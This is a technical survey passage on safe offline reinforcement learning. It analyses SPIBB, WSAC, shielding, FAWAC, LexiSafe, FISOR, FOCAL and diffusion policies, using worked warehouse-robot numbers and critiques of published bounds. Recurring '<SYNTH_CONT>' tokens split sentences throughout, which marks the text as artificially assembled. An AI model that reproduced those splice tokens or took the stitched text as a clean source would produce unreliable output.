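According to SPIBB's main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − [R̂(π) − R̂(π_b)].

V_max is the largest possible discounted total reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and R̂ is the expected reward in the estimated model. The square root bounds the model's error for a pair with N records. It contains 2^|S| because the bound must hold for every possible set of next states. The term in square brackets is the improvement the model predicts, which offsets part of the possible loss.

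Nobody knows the predicted improvement before training. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, leave it out and solve for the number of records:

N = (32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²)) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ).

Laroche and colleagues' first test is a five-by-five grid with 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. Reaching the far corner earns 1, so V_max = 1. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, so a tolerance of ζ = 0.1 is already half of the possible gain. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the bound is 25.6 and its multiplier is 1.28 million, so SPIBB needs about 33 million records of a state-action pair before it may change the policy there.

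When Laroche and colleagues compare SPIBB with other methods, they set the threshold at values such as 5, 10 and 20. At N = 20, the first term of ζ is about 128, even though no policy in the problem can lose more than 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at the thresholds people use, and the evidence that SPIBB performs well there comes from experiments.

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the requirement without changing the algorithm. Their proof replaces each transition that has many possible outcomes with a chain of steps, at each of which the robot either moves to one of the possible states or continues to the next step. Every step has only two outcomes, so 2^|S| shrinks to 2², although the proof needs more states. The required N now grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For the grid, N falls from 33 million to somewhat under 20 million.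 For a problem with 1,000 states and the same settings otherwise, it falls from about 900 million to under 30 million. Both reduced values are still far larger than any threshold in the experiments.

### What SPIBB does in practice

Laroche and colleagues ran the grid experiment 100,000 times with new random data and examined the worst 1 per cent of runs. A learner that optimised its policy in the estimated model beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a very large dataset. The baseline took some actions so rarely that large datasets held only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome made such an action look excellent. SPIBB copied the baseline for such rare actions, and even its worst runs rarely performed worse than the baseline.

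On randomly generated problems with a nearly random baseline, this caution made SPIBB change the baseline too little when datasets were small, and the simple learner did better. With a nearly optimal baseline, SPIBB was the only approach that passed the paper's safety test in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

In continuous problems, exact states almost never repeat, so counting fails. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues gave each record of the same action a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how close its state was to the current one. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst tenth of runs. The SPIBB version raised the average at every threshold of 1 or more, and improved the worst tenth at thresholds of 8 or more. This measure of closeness suits a helicopter's position and speed, but it would make little sense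 for camera images.

A variant lets the policy lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. The theorem does not hold for this variant, because one unlucky record can make the policy drop a good action. It still did better than the original in most tests and was safer. A sensible baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so actions that rarely appear in its data are often worth dropping. When a random policy collected the data instead, the original rule did slightly better.

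### The soft variant

SPIBB either freezes an action's probability or frees it completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give each state an error budget ε instead:

Σ e(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The policy can change a lot between familiar actions and a little towards unfamiliar ones.

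With 200 recorded passes at the junction and δ = 0.05, the error bounds are 0.32 for waiting, 0.36 for crossing slowly, 0.75 for crossing fast and 2.25 for cutting through. The best use of a budget of 0.1 is to move about 0.09 of probability from waiting to crossing fast, which raises the reward to 0.81 and the cost to 0.028. Because the budget limits uncertainty rather than harm, it could instead be used to raise cutting through to 4.9 per cent of passes, which would break the cost limit.

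The simpler of the two guarantees applies when, in the estimated model, the new policy's actions are on average at least as good as the baseline's in every state. The new policy's value is then at most εV_max/(1 − γ) below the baseline's. Limiting this loss to 0.1 on the five-by-five grid requires ε = 0.005. With 20 records of each action, the policy can then move only about 0.3 per cent of its probability.

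The algorithm meets this condition if it stops after one round of improvement. For further rounds, Nadjahi and colleagues assume that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along the baseline's path, and their bound worsens with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). They report safer results and a better average than SPIBB's on a grid and a navigation task.

The budget allows larger policy changes where more data support them, whereas an ordinary trust region has a fixed radius. Nadjahi and colleagues add that, in offline training, a trust region that moves with the policy eventually leads to the policy that is optimal in the estimated model, however wrong that model is.

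### Weighted Safe Actor-Critic

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aim for both guarantees using learned critics instead of counts. Their method, WSAC, compares the policy with a reference π_ref that the learner can query in any state, such as an existing scheduler. If no such reference is available, they suggest using a clone of the behaviour policy that acts at random in states missing from the records, though nothing suggests that the clone is safe in those states.

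WSAC trains each critic f on two quantities. The first is the critic's estimate of how much the new policy's actions differ in value from the recorded ones:

L(π, f) = average over the records of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)],

where f(s, π) is the mean of f over the policy's actions. The second, E(π, f), measures how badly f violates its training equation. It averages the error over the records with weights w(s, a) and takes the worst result over a whole set of weightings. Each round has three steps:

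1. Train the reward critic f_r to minimise L + βE. This gives the new policy the lowest relative reward that still fits the data.
2. Train the cost critic f_c to minimise −λL + βE. This gives the new policy the highest relative cost that still fits the data.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηg(s, a)) and rescale, where η is a step size and g(s, a) = f_r(s, a) − λ max(0, f_c(s, a) − f_c(s, π_ref)).

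After the last round, WSAC returns an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

The critics are adversarial because they are trained to give the policy the least favourable estimates that fit the data. Suppose no recorded robot reversed down the aisle. If the policy begins to reverse, the critics can assign reversing a low reward and a high cost without contradicting any record, and the next update moves the policy away from reversing.

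The penalty in the third step applies only to actions that cost more than the reference's average. With λ = 20 and accurate critics, crossing slowly at the junction is worth 1, crossing fast 0.38 and cutting through −15.6, so the robot learns to cross slowly every time. With λ = 10, crossing fast is worth 1.19, so the robot always crosses fast and incurs twice the cost limit.

#### The theorem for reward and cost

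Let J_r and J_c be the discounted average reward and cost per step. Theorem 5.2 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_r(π_ref) − J_r(π) ≤ O(ε_stat + C₂√ε₁) + ε_opt,

J_c(π) − J_c(π_ref) ≤ O(ε_stat + C₂√ε₁) + ε_opt + V_max/λ.

The sampling error ε_stat shrinks with the square root of the number of records, and the optimisation error ε_opt shrinks with more rounds. The term ε₁ measures how closely the critics' networks can represent the true values, and C₂ measures how well the data cover the reference policy.

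The last term exists because a finite penalty cannot completely rule out a costly action. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so V_max is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the term is 100/λ. Wei and colleagues tested values of λ from 1 to 20, which makes the term at least 5, but an average cost between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 1. The warehouse robot has 0.031 to spare, so it would need λ above 3,200. Such a large penalty also inflates the values in the third step, so the number of rounds needed to keep ε_opt small grows roughly in proportion to λ². An idealised version of the result, with unlimited data and the behaviour policy as the reference, has 1/λ in place of 100/λ, so λ = 33 would be enough.

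The proof has a gap when the reference chooses at random between actions with different costs. It sets the reference's own penalty to zero, since the reference's average cost cannot exceed itself. But the third step penalises single actions, so such a reference is penalised whenever it takes an action that costs more than its average. Suppose the robot could only wait or cross fast, and the reference did each half the time. With λ above 40, WSAC's update would make the robot wait forever and earn nothing, while the reference earns 1. The proof works for a reference that always takes the same action in a given state. The version of WSAC in the experiments penalises differences in average cost, which avoids this problem.

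#### Why the data need to cover only one policy

*Data coverage*, or concentrability, is how well the data represent the states and actions that a policy visits. Wei and colleagues divide the policy's occupancy measure by the data distribution and define C₂ as the root mean square of this ratio over the data. It equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. For the single decision at the junction, with the reference's own records as the data, C₂ is 1 for the reference, 1.8 for the half-slow, half-fast policy, 10 for always cutting through, and infinite for reversing.

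Earlier guarantees for safe offline learning required good coverage of every policy. Wei and colleagues object that the data would then have to include every dangerous action, which is exactly what careful operators avoid. WSAC needs coverage of the reference alone. The proof splits the difference in reward between the reference and the new policy into four parts:

- the reward critic's average error over the data;
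- its average error over the states and actions that the reference visits;
- how much more the critic values the reference's actions than the new policy's, in states that the reference visits;
- how far the critic overstates the new policy's advantage over the data.

Training the critic controls the first two parts, provided that the set of weightings includes the one that reweights the data to match the reference policy's visits. The policy updates control the third. The fourth cannot be large, because the critic assigns the new policy the lowest value relative to the reference that fits the data. None of the parts requires the critic to be accurate along the new policy's path. If the behaviour policy is the reference, the ratio of the reference's visits to those in the data is 1 everywhere, so the data automatically cover the reference.

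Wei and colleagues conjecture that *primal-dual* methods, the Lagrangian methods that adjust λ during training, cannot work with coverage of only one policy. These methods base each adjustment on the estimated cost of the current intermediate policy, so they need accurate estimates for all the intermediate policies. WSAC's λ does not depend on these estimates. They also cite in support a 2022 result by Cui and Du that coverage of a single policy is not enough to solve two-player games offline. The comparison is loose, because the opponent in those games chooses an action in every state, whereas λ is a single number.

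#### How much of the theory the experiments use

The practical version of WSAC compares the policy with the recorded actions, so it never queries a separate reference policy. It also replaces the worst case over many weightings with an ordinary squared error. This version met the cost limit on all four simulated control tasks in the paper's main comparison.

In an experiment on a small problem with a cost limit of 0.1, the full method had an average cost of 0.014 and an average reward of 0.788. Removing the error term E raised the cost to 0.323 and lowered the reward to 0.684. Removing the one-sided penalty changed neither average, although Wei and colleagues credit it with raising the reward. The safety in this test therefore came from E, which keeps the critics consistent with the data.

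### Blocking actions with a shield

If the reference is unsafe, matching its cost does not make the new policy safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a *shield* to SPIBB, which is a rule that blocks actions with too high a risk of leading to an unsafe state. The user lists the unsafe states to avoid and the target states to reach. The user must also know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The method then takes four steps:

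1. Estimate the probability of each transition from the records and put an interval around it. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the true values lie inside them.
2. For each state and action, calculate the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This calculation uses the least favourable probabilities in the intervals and assumes the most careful behaviour after the action.
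3. Block the action unless that chance is greater than 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, share their probability equally among the allowed ones, and run SPIBB on the allowed actions.

The intervals narrow with far less data than SPIBB's theorem requires. On an eight-by-eight grid with four actions, three possible outcomes per action and δ = 0.1, they extend about 0.49 on either side of the estimate when a state-action pair has 20 records, and 0.05 when it has about 1,900.

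With probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows leaves some way to reach a target with a risk of at most θ. This does not bound the risk of the policy SPIBB learns, because the shield checks each action separately and ignores risks already taken. Galesloot and colleagues make this simplification to keep the calculation manageable. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of immediate failure and the robot can be perfectly safe afterwards. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the action every time, but a policy that takes it ten times fails in 65 per cent of runs.

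The reward guarantee also changes, because SPIBB now improves on the shielded baseline, which may earn less than the original baseline if the shield blocks rewarding actions.

Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded versions of SPIBB and of DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes. They ran each of four simulated problems 1,000 times at every dataset size, with δ = 0.1 and SPIBB thresholds of 3 or 7. The largest problem was a simplified Pacman game with 117,649 states and θ = 0.01. In this game, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a slippery grid with holes, neither the shielded nor the unshielded methods reached the goal with small datasets, but the shielded ones learned to avoid the holes while the unshielded ones fell in. With plenty of data, the shielded and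 unshielded methods performed about equally well.

These results measure reward rather than the frequency of violations. Reward is negative only in unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average can still enter one occasionally.

A single value of θ was also hard to choose. With little data, the intervals are so wide that every action in a state may fail the test. The method then allows the least risky action and any others with similar risk, without a guarantee. As the data grow, the intervals narrow and more actions pass, including some that are truly risky. On some of the problems, the shielded baseline therefore performed worse with more data.

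## Imitating recorded actions in proportion to their advantage

SPIBB's counts are of little use when states almost never repeat. Many offline methods instead train the policy to imitate every recorded action, with more weight on those that a critic rates highly. The weight grows exponentially with the estimated advantage, a form that follows from a KL penalty.

### From a KL penalty to a weight

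In a given state, suppose the policy maximises its expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

Σ π(a) A(a) − τ D_KL(π‖π_ref).

The *temperature* τ is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. The solution has the same form as in Safe-Support Q-learning:

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(A(a)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π\*, the objective equals

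τ ln Z − τ D_KL(π‖π\*).

Any other policy therefore falls short of π\* by τ times its divergence from π\*. If the designer limits the divergence from the reference policy instead of penalizing it, the solution has the same form, with τ set so that the divergence equals the limit.

A robot needs a network π_θ that can produce actions, so the next step is to fit one to π\* by minimising D_KL(π\*‖π_θ). When the reference is the behaviour policy, the records are already samples from it. The fit then amounts to maximising

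average over the records of exp(A(s, a)/τ) log π_θ(a|s).

This method, called *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), is ordinary behaviour cloning with a weight on each record. Keswani and colleagues trace AWR to a 2019 paper by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues. Much of its appeal is that training never requires estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities. However, the unadjusted records always make the behaviour policy the reference, whether or not it is safe. To use another reference, the designer would have to multiply each weight by π_ref/π_β.

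### Actions missing from the records

AWR averages only over recorded actions, so it never imitates an unrecorded one, however highly the critic rates it. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) also trains the critic without evaluating unrecorded actions. It trains the action-value towards r + γV(s′) and fits V(s′) near the top of the range of values among the actions recorded in similar states. The four safe methods below all use IQL for reward.

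The ideal policy π\* gives unrecorded actions zero probability, but the fitted network may not. Suppose half of the recorded robots steered 20 degrees left around the pillar and half steered 20 degrees right, and passing on the right has an advantage one unit higher. With τ = 1, π\* steers right in 73 per cent of passes and left in the rest. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 9 degrees to the right and a standard deviation of 18 degrees. It steers within 10 degrees of straight ahead in 38 per cent of passes, although no recorded robot did so. The training loss does not penalize this, because it only measures the probability of recorded actions.

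Zheng and colleagues use a diffusion policy, which can represent two separate routes. Their full method kept the cost within the limit on all six simulated driving tasks. When they replaced the diffusion policy with a Gaussian one, the cost rose on every task and exceeded the limit on five.

### The robot's weights

The table applies the formula to the junction, with τ = 1 and each action's reward as its advantage. (Subtracting the average reward first would change nothing, because Z would absorb the common factor.)

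| Weight | Wait | Slow | Fast | Cut through | Reward | Cost | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50.0% | 40.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.62 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Reward | 17.9% | 38.9% | 23.8% | 19.5% | 1.64 | 0.219 | 0.62 |
| Reward minus 5 × cost | 25.1% | 54.5% | 20.2% | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.022 | 0.16 |
| Reward, without cutting through | 22.2% | 48.3% | 29.5% | 0% | 1.07 | 0.030 | 0.26 |

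Weighting by reward alone gives the same policy that Safe-Support Q-learning reached from the original reference, with a cost more than four times the limit. Each record of cutting through counts about 55 times as much as a record of waiting, so ten such records in a thousand carry a fifth of the total weight. Either subtracting a multiple of the cost from the exponent or deleting the worst action corrects this. Deletion gives slightly more reward here because it doesn't discourage fast crossings.

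Neither correction depends on the cost limit. A penalty of 2.3 times the cost would have been enough to meet the limit, with a reward of 1.09. The right penalty also depends on the temperature, τ. With a penalty of 5, the cost exceeds the limit once τ falls below about 0.32. As τ approaches zero, the robot crosses fast every time, and the cost is twice the limit.

### FAWAC

The team behind LSPC also developed a method that puts the cost into the exponent. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, maximise the reward advantage under two constraints, a cost limit in every state and a KL limit around the behaviour policy. The solution is

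π\*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) exp((A_r(s, a) − νA_c(s, a))/τ).

They call the difference A_r − νA_c a *feasibility-informed* advantage. The multiplier ν can vary from state to state, and FAWAC has three versions that set it differently:

- FAWAC-M trains a second network to output ν(s). Training raises ν(s) where the estimated cost value V_c(s) is above the limit and lowers it elsewhere, up to a maximum of 20.
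- FAWAC-P sets ν to 20 where V_c(s) is above the limit and to zero elsewhere.
- FAWAC-T is for "tempting" datasets, in which most trajectories earn high reward but break the limit. It drops the reward and uses the weight exp(−A_c/τ), on the assumption that imitating such data will earn enough reward anyway.

The learned multiplier ends up close to the simple switch. FAWAC estimates V_c with a version of IQL that uses only recorded actions, so the estimate does not respond to changes in the policy. Once V_c(s) settles on one side of the limit, training pushes ν(s) in the same direction at every step until it reaches zero or 20. FAWAC-P did slightly better on average in the paper's tests, with higher reward and lower cost, which surprised Koirala and colleagues.

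FAWAC-P switches its cost penalty on or off according to the cost of the recorded behaviour, so it can fail where the reference is safe and the penalty is off. At the junction, the estimated cost is at most 0.019, which is below the limit, so ν is zero and the weight does not depend on cost. With the paper's temperature of 2, the new policy's cost is 0.067, which exceeds the limit.

Koirala and colleagues prove that each update from a safe policy exceeds the cost limit by at most 2√(2δ) γ ε_c/(1 − γ)², where δ is the KL limit. This is twice the bound for CPO, because the old and new policies may lie on opposite sides of the behaviour policy, each as far from it as the KL limit allows. The derivation also assumes that some policy can meet the cost limit from every recorded state. Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for real data. It fails most obviously for tempting datasets.

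### LexiSafe

A dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only to break ties. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, apply the same *lexicographic* order to safety and reward, so that reward matters only among policies that already meet the cost limit. (This is a different team from the one that developed SPACE.) LexiSafe trains one policy network in two phases:

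1. The safety phase imitates recorded actions with the weight exp(−β_c A_c).
2. The reward phase continues training the same network with the weight exp(β_r A_r − λA_c).

β_c and β_r are inverse temperatures. (The printed loss for the reward phase has a reversed sign, and as written it would teach the policy to avoid the best actions.) A version for several costs adds a safety phase for each one, in order of importance. A self-driving car could learn to avoid collisions first and to obey traffic rules second.

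The reward phase can undo the safety phase. If it runs to completion with enough data, it reaches the same policy wherever it started. The λ term is meant to prevent this, and a Lagrangian rule raises λ when the estimated total cost exceeds the limit. But LexiSafe estimates that cost from a batch of records, so it measures the behaviour policy's cost rather than the new policy's. For the cautious robot's records the estimate is 0.019, so λ falls to zero and cost no longer affects the reward phase.

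In the published algorithm, the phases alternate at every training step. With equal step sizes, this has the same effect as adding the two weights together. For β_c = β_r = 1 and λ = 0, the robot cuts through in 12 per cent of passes, and the mean cost is 0.136. On the mixed cautious and hurried records, the estimated cost is always 0.14, which is above the limit, so λ keeps rising throughout training, even after the new policy has become safe.

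Yang and colleagues bound how much data LexiSafe needs. For a tolerance ε, the number of records needed grows with 1/ε² and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, and the second term is 100 million when γ = 0.99. The number also grows with the size of the network and with how poorly the data cover the candidate policies. Unlike WSAC's guarantee, the bound requires good coverage of every candidate policy.

A more serious gap is that no theorem bounds the cost of the final policy, which is the one a user would run. The safety theorem bounds the cost of the policy after the safety phase, and the reward theorem bounds the reward of the policy after the reward phase. The combined result only states these two bounds together.

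### How FISOR learns which states are feasible

FAWAC and LexiSafe limit expected cost. FISOR, the feasibility-guided method of Zheng and colleagues, aims for zero violations, so it must first learn from the recorded data which states are feasible.

Training moves the hazard critic Q_h(s, a) towards

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)},

where h is −1 in a safe state and 25 in a violation. The discount factor makes repeated updates converge to a single answer, which approaches the true hazard value as γ approaches 1.

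V_h(s′) should be the lowest hazard value that any action offers in the next state. Taking the minimum over all actions would pick out the critic's underestimates. IQL solves the same problem for reward with an asymmetric loss, and FISOR reverses it. It fits V_h by minimising the average over the records of

|ω − 1{u > 0}| u², with u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s).

With ω = 0.9, a recorded action whose hazard is below V_h counts nine times as much as one whose hazard is the same distance above it. V_h therefore settles towards the low end of the recorded hazards, at a point statisticians call an *expectile*. As ω approaches 1, V_h approaches the lowest hazard among the recorded actions.

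At 0.9, the expectile can still be well above the minimum. Suppose that half of the recorded robots in some state braked, for a hazard value of −1, and half ran into the marked zone, for a value of 25. The average is 12 and the minimum is −1, but the expectile is 1.6. Because this is above zero, FISOR would treat the state as infeasible, even though half of the recorded actions were safe. In this example, V_h falls to zero only when about 74 per cent of the recorded actions are safe. If a violation scored 1 instead of 25, 10 per cent would be enough.

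The score of 25 therefore sets how cautious the method is. Zheng and colleagues chose it because FISOR worked best when V_h averaged about zero, and a user can check that average without running the policy. They also found that a lower ω gave a smaller and more cautious feasible region in a small navigation problem.

When Zheng and colleagues judged feasibility by ordinary cost values instead of the hazard value, the normalised reward fell on all eight tasks, from an average of 0.39 to −0.03, and the cost exceeded the limit on two of them. Approximation errors had made the infeasible region far too large.

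### FISOR's two kinds of weight

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the best policy within a KL limit of the behaviour policy as π\*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) w(s, a). The weight w depends on the state:

- In a feasible state, where V_h(s) ≤ 0, the weight is exp(α₁A_r(s, a)) for actions with Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0 and zero for all others.
- In an infeasible state, the weight is exp(−α₂A_h(s, a)), where A_h = Q_h − V_h.

The constants α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5 correspond to temperatures of 1/3 and 1/5. If the records have no reward labels, the first exponential becomes 1 and the policy simply imitates the safe actions.

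If the hazard critic were exact and outcomes were predictable, the filter alone would keep the policy safe. An action with Q_h ≤ 0 leads to a state from which some safe continuation exists, and in that state the policy again chooses only such actions. At the junction, a strict filter removes both fast crossings and cutting through, since each carries some cost. With τ = 1, the robot then crosses slowly in 68.5 per cent of passes and waits in the rest.

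All the advantages come from critics that do not depend on the policy, so FISOR can train its reward critic, hazard critic and policy separately. In methods that train them together, errors pass from one to another. But the separation loses some reward, because A_r describes the best policy for reward *without* the safety constraint. Suppose the aisle on the left leads only to the marked zone, where cutting through gives a reward of 4, and the aisle on the right has a safe crossing that gives a reward of 1. The reward critic assigns left a higher value, so the robot turns left. The filter then forbids cutting through, and the robot gets no reward.

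In infeasible states, the weighting mostly gives more weight to actions that delay a violation. Every violation scores 25, so the hazard values of actions that lead to one differ only because of the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to a violation in one step has a hazard value of 24.7, and an action that delays it for ten steps has one of 22.5. Before any cap on the weights, the second action gets about 68,000 times as much weight as the first. Inside the zone, the exact hazard value is 25 for every action, because the formula keeps the larger of the present and future values. All actions therefore get the same weight, and the policy copies the data.

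Zheng and colleagues tested the infeasible branch by setting its weight to zero on six driving tasks. The average cost rose from 0.5 to 4.1 times the limit. This supports training the policy in infeasible states, but it is weak evidence for the particular weight, because a weight of zero removes all training there. Plain imitation in those states would have been a fairer comparison.

### Errors in the exponent

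Keswani and colleagues make the main objection to exponential weights. Suppose the estimated advantage equals the true one plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The error multiplies the weight by exp(error/τ), and the variance of this factor is

e^(σ²/τ²) (e^(σ²/τ²) − 1).

When σ = τ, the variance is 4.7 and the average weight is 1.6 times its correct value. When σ = 2τ, the variance is about 2,900 and the average weight is 7.4 times its correct value. The increase in average weight would cancel out if the errors were equally large for all actions, but critics are usually least accurate about rare actions, so those actions tend to gain weight.

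Suppose the robot at the junction follows the policy that subtracts five times the cost, and σ is 2 for cutting through and zero for the other actions. In about one training run in 44, the error favours cutting through by at least two standard deviations. The robot then cuts through in at least 9 per cent of passes, and its cost is at least 0.11, over twice the limit.

A large penalty on cost magnifies errors in the cost advantage in the same way. With FAWAC's penalty of 20 and temperature of 2, an error of 0.1 in A_c shifts the exponent by 1. In FISOR's infeasible branch, errors with a standard deviation of only 0.4 give the variance of 2,900, even though hazard values range from −1 to 25.

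The usual fix is to *clip* the weights at a maximum, as LSPC and FISOR do. Clipping keeps a single record from dominating an update, but it gives all actions above the cap the same weight. With FISOR's settings, the weight reaches its cap of 100 in feasible states when the reward advantage is about 1.5, and its cap of 150 in infeasible states when an action's hazard value is 1.0 below V_h.

The resulting bias is not always harmful. Without the hazard filter, weighting the robot's actions by reward at FISOR's temperature would make it cut through the hazard in 97 per cent of passes. The cap reduces this to 13 per cent, but the mean cost is still 0.196, so clipping cannot replace a constraint on cost.

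### Following the critic's slope

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, replaces the exponential weights with the slope of the critic. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Seohong Park and colleagues, which found that methods of this kind often make better use of a critic than weighted imitation does. FOCAL's policy is a conditional variational autoencoder like LSPC's. For each recorded action a, the network produces a reconstruction â, and training minimises

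- ‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â) if the state and the action both look feasible;
- ‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â) if both look infeasible.

The method applies the same kind of penalty to the latent codes as LSPC does. The squared distance keeps the reconstruction close to the record, while the critic moves it towards more reward or less hazard. The method uses only one critic's gradient for each record, so the designer does not have to choose a weight between reward and safety. It leaves out records on which the state and the action conflict.

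Keswani and colleagues prove that the target for a feasible record is the recorded action plus λ_r/2 times the slope of the reward critic. For example, if a robot crossed at 1 metre per second and the estimated reward rises by 0.4 for each extra metre per second, λ_r = 0.5 moves the target to 1.1 metres per second. If the slopes of the reward and hazard critics are at most L_r and L_h, the target lies within λ_r L_r/2 of the recorded action, and its estimated hazard is at most λ_r L_r L_h/2. This bound is above zero, so a target can be slightly unsafe even by the hazard critic's estimate. The bound covers only the training targets, and the policy may produce other actions when it runs.

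#### The variance theorem

Their main theorem compares how critic errors affect the two kinds of update. For AWR without clipping, the variance is the exponential expression above. For FOCAL, it is at most a constant times the variance of the critic's error. Doubling σ from τ to 2τ multiplies AWR's variance by more than 600, but FOCAL's bound by only four.

The comparison flatters FOCAL in several ways:

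- AWR in practice clips its weights, and the theorem does not cover clipping.
- The theorem adds random noise to each decoded action, which the training loss leaves out, and the bound grows without limit as that noise shrinks. Without the noise, the update depends on the slope of the critic's error. An error can be small everywhere and still have a steep slope.
- AWR uses the critic only at recorded actions. FOCAL uses it at reconstructed ones, where the data may be thinner and σ larger.

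The last difference also gives FOCAL its advantage. AWR can only choose among recorded actions, whereas FOCAL can try a speed slightly higher than any in the records. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the critic is just outside the data.

#### The ablations

Keswani and colleagues addressed the point about clipping more directly by training a version of FOCAL with clipped AWR in place of the slope terms, using FISOR's caps and leaving everything else unchanged. On a running robot and a circling drone, the AWR version's cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit several times, while the original's stayed below it throughout. This is the best evidence for their argument, though it covers only two tasks with three training runs each.

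FOCAL also varies how widely it samples latent codes when the policy runs. It draws them from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1 in states that appear far from any violation and as little as 0.1 near the edge of the feasible region. The policy then discards the candidates that appear hazardous and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. The table gives costs as multiples of the limit for the two tasks where the sampling width mattered most.

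| Task | Width 1.0 | Width 0.5 | Width 0.1 | Adaptive width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving to a goal | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| Drone flying forward | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

Only the adaptive width met the limit on both tasks. Always sampling close to the centre did not make the drone safer, perhaps because very similar candidates leave the filter little to choose from. The adaptive width's costs varied by 0.3 to 0.4 between training runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

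Neither exponential weights nor slopes can correct a hazard critic that gives an action the wrong sign. Keswani and colleagues checked the critic's judgements against what happened later in each episode. On the three tasks where violations occurred, the critic had approved the action in 12.5 to 25.7 per cent of the steps that preceded a violation. Some of these apparent errors may be due to the policy, since a violation can still follow a safe action if the robot acts badly afterwards.

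## Training a diffusion policy to choose safe actions

Advantage weights change which recorded actions a policy imitates, but the policy must still be flexible enough to fit the reweighted actions. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by removing noise from a random vector in several steps, can represent the two routes round the pillar separately, while a Gaussian policy blurs them together. However, the probability that a diffusion policy gives to a particular action is hard to calculate, and KL limits, ratio caps and advantage-weighted regression all use that probability.

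### From noise to an action

Training starts by adding noise to recorded actions. For each recorded action a, it draws a random vector z from a standard bell curve and mixes the two:

a_t = α_t a + σ_t z.

The designer chooses α_t and σ_t for every noise level t. At the lowest level, a_t is almost the recorded action, and at the highest it is almost pure noise. A network z_θ receives the noisy action, the state and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of

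‖z − z_θ(a_t, s, t)‖².

Many combinations of action and noise give the same a_t, so the network cannot recover z exactly. It minimizes its squared error by predicting the average noise over these combinations. Subtracting the predicted noise then gives the average of the recorded actions that could have produced a_t.

To choose an action, the policy draws a random vector and treats it as an action at the highest noise level. It estimates the clean action, mixes this estimate with the predicted noise to get an action at a slightly lower noise level, and repeats until no noise remains.

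For the records in which half of the robots passed the pillar at 20 degrees left and half at 20 degrees right, a perfect network would estimate the clean angle as 20 tanh(αa_t/σ²) degrees to the right. Here α² + σ² = 1, and a_t is in units of 20 degrees. The table shows one four-step run starting from a random draw of 0.5.

| Step | α | Noisy value | Estimated clean angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0° |
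| 2 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 4° right |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 11° right |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 20° right |

The first estimate points straight at the pillar, because pure noise contains no information about which route to take and the best guess is the average of the two routes. As the noise falls, the estimate moves to the right-hand route. A draw of −0.5 would have led to the left-hand route.

The four-step diffusion policy steers within 10 degrees of straight ahead in about 8 per cent of passes, compared with 38 per cent for a Gaussian policy. More steps reduce the diffusion policy's share further, but a real network never reaches zero. Its output changes smoothly with the random draw, so a few draws between those that lead left and those that lead right still steer nearly straight ahead.

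Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline datasets often have several such clusters of actions. A diffusion policy's added flexibility does not make it safe, because it copies harmful actions as faithfully as harmless ones. Trained on the mixed cautious and hurried warehouse records, it would cut through the marked zone in 10.5 per cent of passes, the same rate as in the records.

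### The missing probability

A Gaussian policy has a formula for the probability of any action. For a diffusion policy, the probability of an action is the total probability of every sequence of denoising steps that could produce it, and this total has no simple formula. Numerical methods can approximate it, but they must evaluate the network many times for each action, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

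This rules out using several earlier methods directly. Advantage-weighted regression maximises a weighted average of log π(a|s). A KL penalty requires the difference between log π(a|s) and log π_β(a|s), and a ratio cap requires π(a|s)/π_β(a|s).

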